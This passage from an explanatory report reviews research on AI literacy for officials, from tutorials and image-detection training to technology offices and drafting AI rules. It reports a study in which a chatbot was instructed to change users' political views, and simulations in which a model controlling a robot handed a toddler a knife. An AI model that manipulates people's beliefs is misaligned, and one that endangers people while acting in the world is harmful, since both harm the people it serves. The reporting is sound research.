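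People who used the interactive articles improved on three of the four topics. On datasets, their average score rose from 0.53 to 0.67, but the average for people who had no tutorial also rose, from 0.46 to 0.58. After adjusting for starting scores, the researchers found no significant difference between the interactive, plain-text and no-tutorial groups. Their conclusion that simulations "effectively enhance AI literacy" therefore depends mainly on before-and-after gains. The articles may have helped more with questions about topics that participants had not been assigned. On these questions, people who had used an interactive article did better than people who had no tutorial, but about as well as people who had read the plain text.

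Scores on the language model questions fell in all three groups. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models are less intuitive than a subject such as fairness. That could explain why people failed to learn from a lesson, but not why those who had no lesson also did worse the second time. The later questions may have been harder. The interactive article was also a poor match for the chatbots people use. It let readers hide a word in a sentence and see how a model would fill the gap, whereas a chatbot continues a text from where it stops.

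Participants became more confident even as their scores fell. Self-rated AI literacy rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5 among people who used the interactive article on language models, and by 0.15 among those who read the plain text. An official who left such a lesson more confident but no better informed might be less inclined to consult a specialist.

### Looking inside a model

Another approach is to let people see a model's calculations. A language model processes text in a series of layers. PatchLens, a browser-based tool, shows which words the model's internal state is closest to at each layer, so users can watch an answer form. Users can also change that state. A model normally completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but if the user replaces part of its internal state with the same part from a matching sentence about the Eiffel Tower, it can answer "Paris" instead. This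 is hard to reconcile with the theory that a model looks up its answers in a database.

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared the tool of that name with Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive diagram of a small, older language model. They recruited 61 people with no formal background in AI for a session of about an hour and assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer. On a 13-question multiple-choice test afterwards, the PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group averaged 8.66.

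The result is inconclusive. The data are compatible with PatchLens users scoring anywhere from 2.78 questions lower to 0.34 higher than Transformer Explainer users, so Transformer Explainer may well have taught people more. The experiment also can't show how much either tool taught, because nobody took the test beforehand and there was no group without a tool. PatchLens users did especially badly on questions about the difference between generating and retrieving an answer, and between a confident model and a correct one. Someone who misses these distinctions could easily hold the database theory.

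The PatchLens group nevertheless rated their understanding slightly higher (3.45 out of 5, compared with 3.30), although that difference could also be due to chance. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher. Self-ratings can therefore help identify who knows more, but they are a poor way to decide which of two lessons works better.

The groups differed most clearly in how they used the tools. In the PatchLens group, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of 29 in the Transformer Explainer group. Some were testing ideas about memory. The PatchLens tutorial explains that a model has access only to its weights and the text it is given, and one participant tried the prompt "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". Part of the difference comes from the design of the tools, because PatchLens does nothing until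 the user enters a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running. Still, policymakers may benefit more from getting into the habit of checking claims about a system than from memorising a correct description of it.

A good lesson can also reduce confidence. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used one of the same techniques on a language model. The students who had been most confident at the start became less sure that they could explain how such models produce text, though they were making competent observations about the model. Measuring only their confidence would have made the workshop look like a failure for them.

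### Training intelligence analysts

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 session for 32 American intelligence analysts, government employees whose work includes judging AI-generated material. The analysts judged whether each of 40 images was a photograph or AI-generated, attended a 30-minute talk, and then judged 40 different images. Half of them saw one set first and half saw the other, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not be mistaken for an effect of the training.

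Before the talk, the analysts were right 72% of the time, about the same as members of the public in earlier research. The training raised their accuracy by 9 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 14 points on real photographs but only 4 points on AI-generated images, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. In several earlier experiments, by contrast, people became better at spotting fakes but also more likely to reject genuine pictures. Kamali and colleagues suggest that their larger and more varied set of examples may explain the difference. The talk also included real photographs with odd features, such as distortion from file compression, to show that a flaw does not prove an image is fake.

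Reducing false alarms matters a great deal when most images are real. The table applies the experiment's estimates to a hypothetical analyst who checks 1,000 images, 100 of which are AI-generated.

| | AI-generated images flagged | Real photographs flagged | Share of flagged images that are AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78 of 100 | 297 of 900 | 21% |
| After training | 82 of 100 | 169 of 900 | 33% |

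Even after the training, two out of three images that the analyst flagged would be genuine. Missing a fake can also cause harm. In December 2025, Network Rail halted trains in Lancaster, England, after somebody posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged bridge, and 32 services ran late.

This experiment gives better evidence of a practical improvement than the others because it measured a task close to the analysts' own work. But the researchers tested the analysts immediately after the talk and did not check how much they remembered later. The talk taught the visible signs of AI-generated images, not how image generators work. People can get better at using those signs without a more accurate mental model of the generators, much as Kempton's householders could keep warm with the wrong theory of the thermostat.

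### A workshop for politicians

In *The Design and Evaluation of a Hands-on AI Literacy Workshop for Politicians*, Hopsø and Svanæs set out to teach lawmakers in Norway about AI. They began by interviewing five people aged 18 to 27 with no background in computing. All five knew that AI models are trained, but only one could give any details about the process. The interviewees accepted that AI is not human but still spoke of it as if it were. One said that ChatGPT was "very kind", apparently without considering that its developers had designed it to seem so. Hopsø and Svanæs also interviewed five AI experts and used their answers to draw up 22 learning goals.

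The resulting workshop lasts three hours and relies on physical and group exercises. In one, participants get a board with pins that mark the sizes and prices of houses already sold. They stretch a piece of string across the board to fit the pins as closely as possible, then use it to predict the price of a house of 150 square metres. The pins are the training data and the string is the model, a simple version of the equation that the bank in the first section fitted to its records. In another exercise, participants train software to recognise squares, circles and triangles, and see how their choice of examples affects its answers. In a third, they rate job applicants using data on a company's current staff, to see how past hiring can produce biased ratings.

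Three young politicians, all male and aged 15 to 17, tried the workshop. The study used observation and follow-up interviews, with no test or comparison group. All three found the workshop useful. One said that people on his side of politics often dismissed bias as not real, and that the workshop helped people understand why it can occur. This is encouraging because a lesson that sounds partisan would be of little use in a parliament.

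Hopsø and Svanæs conclude that the participants achieved the learning goals, but three favourable interviews cannot establish that. They describe the workshop as a pilot, and they chose young politicians because members of parliament are hard to recruit. They found no earlier research on courses for lawmakers. They did not test whether an adult legislator would learn as much, remember it when a bill came up, or vote differently as a result.

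### Warning people about persuasion

A much shorter intervention had a clearer effect on behaviour. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, who gave their views on a political issue and then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The others saw no warning.

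Without the warning, people moved an average of 8.4 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this movement by about 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. It had no significant effect on people's general trust in AI. In the second experiment, some participants were also told which side the chatbot would take, but this did not detectably reduce the movement any further.

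The warning worked, but the experiments don't show that it corrected anyone's mental model, because Orchinik and Rand did not test what people knew about language models. It told people that a chatbot might be trying to influence them. Someone who thinks chatbots look up their answers in a database can still act on that advice, but it would not help a legislator decide whether a company can delete a home address from a model's weights.

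It is also unclear whether the warning makes people more discerning or just more stubborn. The experiments were about political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so resisting the chatbot was not necessarily a mistake. The same warning might do harm if a chatbot were correcting a false belief about vaccines. Participants read the warning shortly before the conversation, and the experiments did not test whether its effect lasts.

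### When corrections go out of date

Anyone who teaches people about AI has to decide which beliefs are wrong, and the answer can change. Hopsø and Svanæs counted as a common misconception the belief that AI models are good at any kind of task. Most of the young people they interviewed thought, for example, that an AI system for driving cars would also be good at language. A system trained only to drive still isn't, but it would now be wrong to conclude that every AI model is limited to one kind of task.

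In November 2026, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* by Artificial Analysis reported a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes per task with different rooms and lighting. One of the models was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In other research, Astra handled objects better than leading models built specifically to control robots, according to *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026).

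Even expert assessments of such abilities can become outdated within months. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that language models mostly failed at moving a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks by supervising a controller already trained for the purpose. By late November, language models held the top two places in a robot-control index described in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. The index showed a more than ninefold improvement in three months, after a 2.4-fold improvement in the previous year. But robots were still slow, and most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

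These models are also much less reliable when controlling a robot than when responding to text. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always responded safely when given a description in words. But when they controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these figures do not measure how often they would happen in a real home.

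In 2023, the think tank Chatham House tried to correct policymakers' beliefs about AI by listing common assumptions with a counterpoint to each. One assumption was that AI has unlimited potential to do anything that normally requires human intelligence. The table compares parts of the counterpoint to this assumption with the evidence from late 2026.

| Chatham House in 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
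| AI had shown only that it could imitate narrow parts of human intelligence in certain narrow tasks | The same general-purpose models can converse, write code and control a simulated robot |
| Companies had not yet deployed self-driving vehicles at scale, and free-moving robots were mostly experimental | Specialised robots carry passengers and patrol battlefields, according to Bhamidipaty and colleagues, but general-purpose household robots are not yet common |
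| Success in digital settings did not prove that AI would succeed in the physical world | Language models now lead Playground's robot-control index, but safe behaviour in text does not guarantee safe behaviour with a robot |

An official who learned the first two points in 2023 and never revised them would now underestimate AI. The third point is still good advice for anyone deciding whether a product is safe. Chatham House allowed for rapid change, saying that breakthroughs might be "right around the corner". It also had reason to be sceptical, given the poor record of predictions about robots. Bhamidipaty and colleagues recall a South Korean minister who forecast in 2005 that every household would have a robot by 2020.

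Practical advice about spotting AI-generated material can become outdated just as quickly. The analysts' training used pictures from 2024 and pointed out flaws such as malformed hands and garbled lettering. As image generators improve, those flaws will become rarer, and an analyst who treats normal hands as a sign of a real photograph will accept more fakes. The trainers did warn against relying on any single clue.

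Claims about what AI cannot do probably become outdated fastest. An explanation of how developers train a model stays useful longer, if students do not take it as a limit on what the model can do. Questions stay useful even longer. Chatham House, for example, suggested that whenever somebody mentions AI in a policy discussion, officials should ask what type it is, who built it, whether they built it for this purpose, and whether it is already in use.

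## Building technical knowledge into government

Governments can employ people whose job is to keep up with AI and the laws proposed to govern it. A legislator who learned in 2023 what AI could do would have had to learn it again by 2026, while also dealing with hospitals, roads and taxes. Legislators in 48 American states introduced at least 1,346 bills on AI in 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says congressional aides come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI".

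### Technology assessment offices

From 1972 to 1995, Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Committee chairs requested studies, and a board of about a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the reports. The requesting committee received the full report, and every member of Congress could read a summary. The office produced about 750 reports, or roughly 33 a year. Some requests needed only a quick answer, while the most detailed studies cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

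Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. By then it cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, though not all of it concerned AI. Zach Graves, who co-wrote a 2018 paper on reviving the office, thinks a modern version would cost closer to $100 million. It would also have to suit a Congress in which committees matter less.

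The number of reports does not show whether they improved any laws. Committees chose the subjects, so when a law followed a report's advice, the committee may have wanted that law anyway. The board gave both parties a reason to trust the office, but it may also have discouraged blunt conclusions.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 to take on the OTA's old mission. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

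Germany never closed its parliamentary technology office, which published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT appeared. The study came early enough to inform the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, but it may not have been influential. Its influence would be hard to trace because so much of the AI law that applies in Germany comes from the EU.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department rather than Parliament, tests advanced AI models. This gives its staff their own evidence, so they need not rely entirely on what a company tells them about its model. The government exempted the institute from the usual limits on civil service pay so that it could compete with AI companies for staff. Congress also competes with these companies for staff but cannot match the salaries and shares they offer.

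The evidence about these four bodies is mostly reports, staff numbers and the opinions of people who know them, and none of it measures an effect on rules. The case for them therefore depends on the more general claim that officials who receive good information will use it. Researchers have tested that claim, mostly on subjects other than AI.

### How officials respond to evidence

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors who were attending a convention. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities in the control group were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Because most of the invited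 mayors stayed away, the average effect of an invitation was much smaller:

0.379 × 10 ≈ 3.8 percentage points

This is strong evidence because the researchers checked what governments did long after the session. But reminder letters are cheap, a mayor can introduce them without a coalition, and no industry loses money because of them. Strict AI rules seldom have these advantages. Hjort and colleagues accept that the session may have worked partly by drawing attention to unpaid taxes, although it did not lead mayors to adopt another common policy for collecting those taxes.

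In a separate experiment, 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They then saw the results of a real study. On average, their estimates moved towards those results, but about a quarter of the officials did not change theirs.

How far people should move depends on how precise the study is. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared people's reactions with a standard formula:

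new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = variance of old estimate ÷ (variance of old estimate + variance of study result)

Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures uncertainty. Suppose an official expects human review to cut a system's error rate by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3, and a study finds a cut of only 2 points.

| Study | Standard deviation of its result | k | Official's new estimate |
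|---|---|---|---|
| Large and precise | 1 | 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9 | 10 − (0.9 × 8) = 2.8 points |
| Small and imprecise | 6 | 9 ÷ (9 + 36) = 0.2 | 10 − (0.2 × 8) = 8.4 points |

An official who ignored precision would make the same change in both cases, and so learn too little from the large study or too much from the small one.

Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 people connected with development programmes, about a fifth of them policymakers and the rest researchers or staff of aid agencies. The participants paid too little attention to precision and responded more to good news than to bad. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the formula would give, and to be too sure of it. Policymakers began with more optimistic and confident estimates than researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. But the two groups did not differ significantly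 in their biases, so a government that hired researchers might get better-informed estimates without removing the biases.

People gave somewhat more weight to a study's precision when they saw its sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval, the usual way to show a range of plausible values. A technology office could include sample sizes in its summaries with almost no extra work.

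Political attitudes can distort even simple arithmetic. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard and colleagues gave Danish politicians the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two schools and asked which school did better. The politicians had to work out for themselves that 84% of parents were satisfied at one school and 75% at the other. When the schools were called A and B, about three-quarters got it right, whatever their politics. Other politicians saw the same figures with one school labelled public and the other private. In this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, 84% to 98% answered correctly when the result suited their views, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views it most contradicted.

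More evidence did not help in a third experiment, where the gap between politicians who liked the answer and those who disliked it tended to widen as the number of results rose from one to five. A council member who opposes hiring software might misread an audit table in the same way, even with the skill to read it.

American officials seem more open to persuasion. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) presented local and state policymakers with established expert findings on three policy debates, and they moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party. *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* (Hicks, Bondi and colleagues) found the study almost perfectly replicable. Lee's participants were given the experts' findings, while the Danish politicians had to work out an answer from a table. This may explain the difference, although the subjects and countries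 also differed. If it does, a technology office should state its conclusions plainly and not leave members to find them in the data.

Briefings can influence legislators' actions as well as their views. According to the Niskanen Center, state legislators whom Adam Zelizer briefed on pending bills became more likely to cosponsor those bills.

### Teaching officials to judge evidence

Officials who want evidence may still be poor judges of it. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred large studies and studies from places like their own, but had no preference between experiments and observational studies. Yet if schools that buy an AI tutor have richer pupils, an observational study that simply compares their results with other schools' would make the tutor look better than it is. A randomised experiment would avoid this bias.

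Training can teach the difference. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) describes an experiment with Pakistani "deputy ministers", its term for recruits to the elite civil service who had passed a highly competitive exam. A lottery gave each official either a book on how to identify causes from data or a self-help book. Each group watched lectures by its book's author, wrote essays and discussed how to apply the ideas.

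The officials then chose between giving schoolchildren treatment for worms and building school computer labs, a decision the government faced. They read a summary of a randomised trial on the long-term benefits of deworming, and chose again. Among those trained in causal reasoning, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. Only those who had underestimated the benefits changed their choice, as one would expect if they were responding to the trial. The trained group also did better in regular government assessments of research methods and public policy some months later. Unlike most research on AI training, the experiment measured both knowledge and decisions.

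The same researchers later tested a course on AI itself. Their registered plan, *Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021), was to assign 300 officials to a workshop on the benefits of AI, one on its dangers, or none. *AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports that AI training made senior officials more willing to adopt AI and increased the money they allocated to digitisation. Training in what the paper calls "AI fairness activism" reduced both. Citizens gave higher ratings to officials who had the AI training, particularly for their handling of land disputes, and lower ratings to those who had the fairness training.

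This is unusually direct evidence that teaching officials about AI can change policy, but it does not show that the officials understood AI better. The main outcomes in the registered plan were officials' ratings of AI's benefits and their policy decisions, and did not include a test of knowledge. Higher spending on digital services is also not necessarily better policy. The two kinds of training pushed officials in opposite directions, so whoever designs such a course may influence government decisions.

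### Courses, fellowships and who pays for them

The evidence for most courses for officials is much weaker. In January 2026 Pakistan's civil service academy introduced an AI module to 108 trainees (ProPakistani's *Govt Introduces New Training Module for Civil Servants*, 2026). In August Pakistan and Alibaba Cloud, which sells computing services, launched a programme for senior officials (MEA Tech Watch's *Pakistan launches AI leadership programme for public sector with Alibaba Cloud*, 2026). The announcements give attendance and aims but include no results.

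Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs a three-day boot camp for congressional staff. It provides flights from Washington, accommodation and meals, and gives participants a certificate at the end, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI*. The programme is for permanent mid-level and senior staff, many of whom help write bills.

*Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the programme for that August's boot camp, lists 24 aides from both parties and 15 sessions on subjects from computer chips to the law. The session on data covered biases and their "non-obvious proxies". An aide would need to understand these proxies to see why deleting gender from a hiring model may not make it fair. One participant worked for Representative Jay Obernolte. In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had released a draft law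 of nearly 270 pages on advanced AI models. The boot camp therefore reaches people who could use what they learn, but Stanford HAI reports no test of their knowledge and no comparison of their later work with that of other aides.

Fellowships last longer and put specialists inside government offices. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places experts on new technologies in Congress and federal agencies. An office can then ask its own fellow about a company's claim instead of asking the company. It is not known how many bills have changed as a result.

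Critics object that such fellowships too often have links to the technology industry, and courses raise the same concern. At the Stanford boot camp, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, spoke at a dinner on "U.S.-led Innovation", and John Hennessy, who chairs the board of Google's parent company, spoke on the last evening. Academics led most of the other sessions. Hammond notes that Nvidia has many chip experts but also a commercial interest in the rules on selling chips. A company can accurately teach aides how chips train a model but leave out the arguments for restricting chip exports, so the aides would understand the technology better but also adopt the company's view of how to regulate it.

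Kosar still regards privately funded fellowships as broadly good, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. One of the aides at the boot camp had been an AI policy fellow with a House committee and now leads a congressman's work on AI. This is how the arrangement is meant to work, though one example doesn't show how many fellows stay. An office without a fellow may also have to rely on lobbyists, who have a greater interest in the outcome. Kosar would prefer that Congress hire such people itself. It can, but voters often think it already has too many staff, and few politicians want to argue otherwise.

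Neither side has good data. A programme that received more requests for fellows than it could fill could choose offices by lottery, then compare the bills of offices with and without fellows a few years later. Until somebody does this, the Pakistani experiment is the best reason to take the objection seriously, since it found that a course's emphasis affected spending.

Some legislators bring technical knowledge with them. New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation* (2024) cites earlier research finding that state legislators trained in science or engineering often champion evidence-based policies, and that colleagues trust them for scientific information. The project planned to track these legislators' work on AI bills, so it does not yet offer findings on that work. A degree in a field such as chemistry also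 does not teach legislators how language models work.

### Questions for drafters

Aides with no specialist to consult can use written guides. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary profile of generative AI for organisations that build or use it. The profile sorts the risks into 12 categories and suggests ways to manage them. A drafter can use the list to look for harms that a bill does not address, but the profile does not explain how to word a clause.

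Lin offers a question for each of the six misconceptions and applies most of these questions to the AI policies of scientific publishers and associations. The publisher SAGE, for instance, warns that a model trained on data up to a certain year may have incomplete knowledge of a subject. Lin asks whether the system in use relies only on its weights or can also look up current information, and how anyone verifies its main claims.

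The same question exposes a fault in this invented clause:

*No public agency shall answer enquiries about benefits with an AI system trained on data more than 12 months old.*

The clause would ban a system that was trained 18 months ago but looks up the current benefit rules before each answer. It would allow a system trained three months ago that cannot look anything up, even if the rules changed last week. The drafter has regulated the age of the training data, when the aim was to give people correct answers. A better version would regulate the answers:

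*A public agency that answers enquiries about benefits with an AI system shall test its answers against the current rules every month, and whenever those rules change, and shall publish the error rate.*

This version applies to both systems and would still make sense if developers changed how they train models. Lin has not tested whether drafters who use the questions write better rules. Under the new clause, legislators would still have to decide how many wrong answers are too many, and the agency would need someone who could design a fair test.
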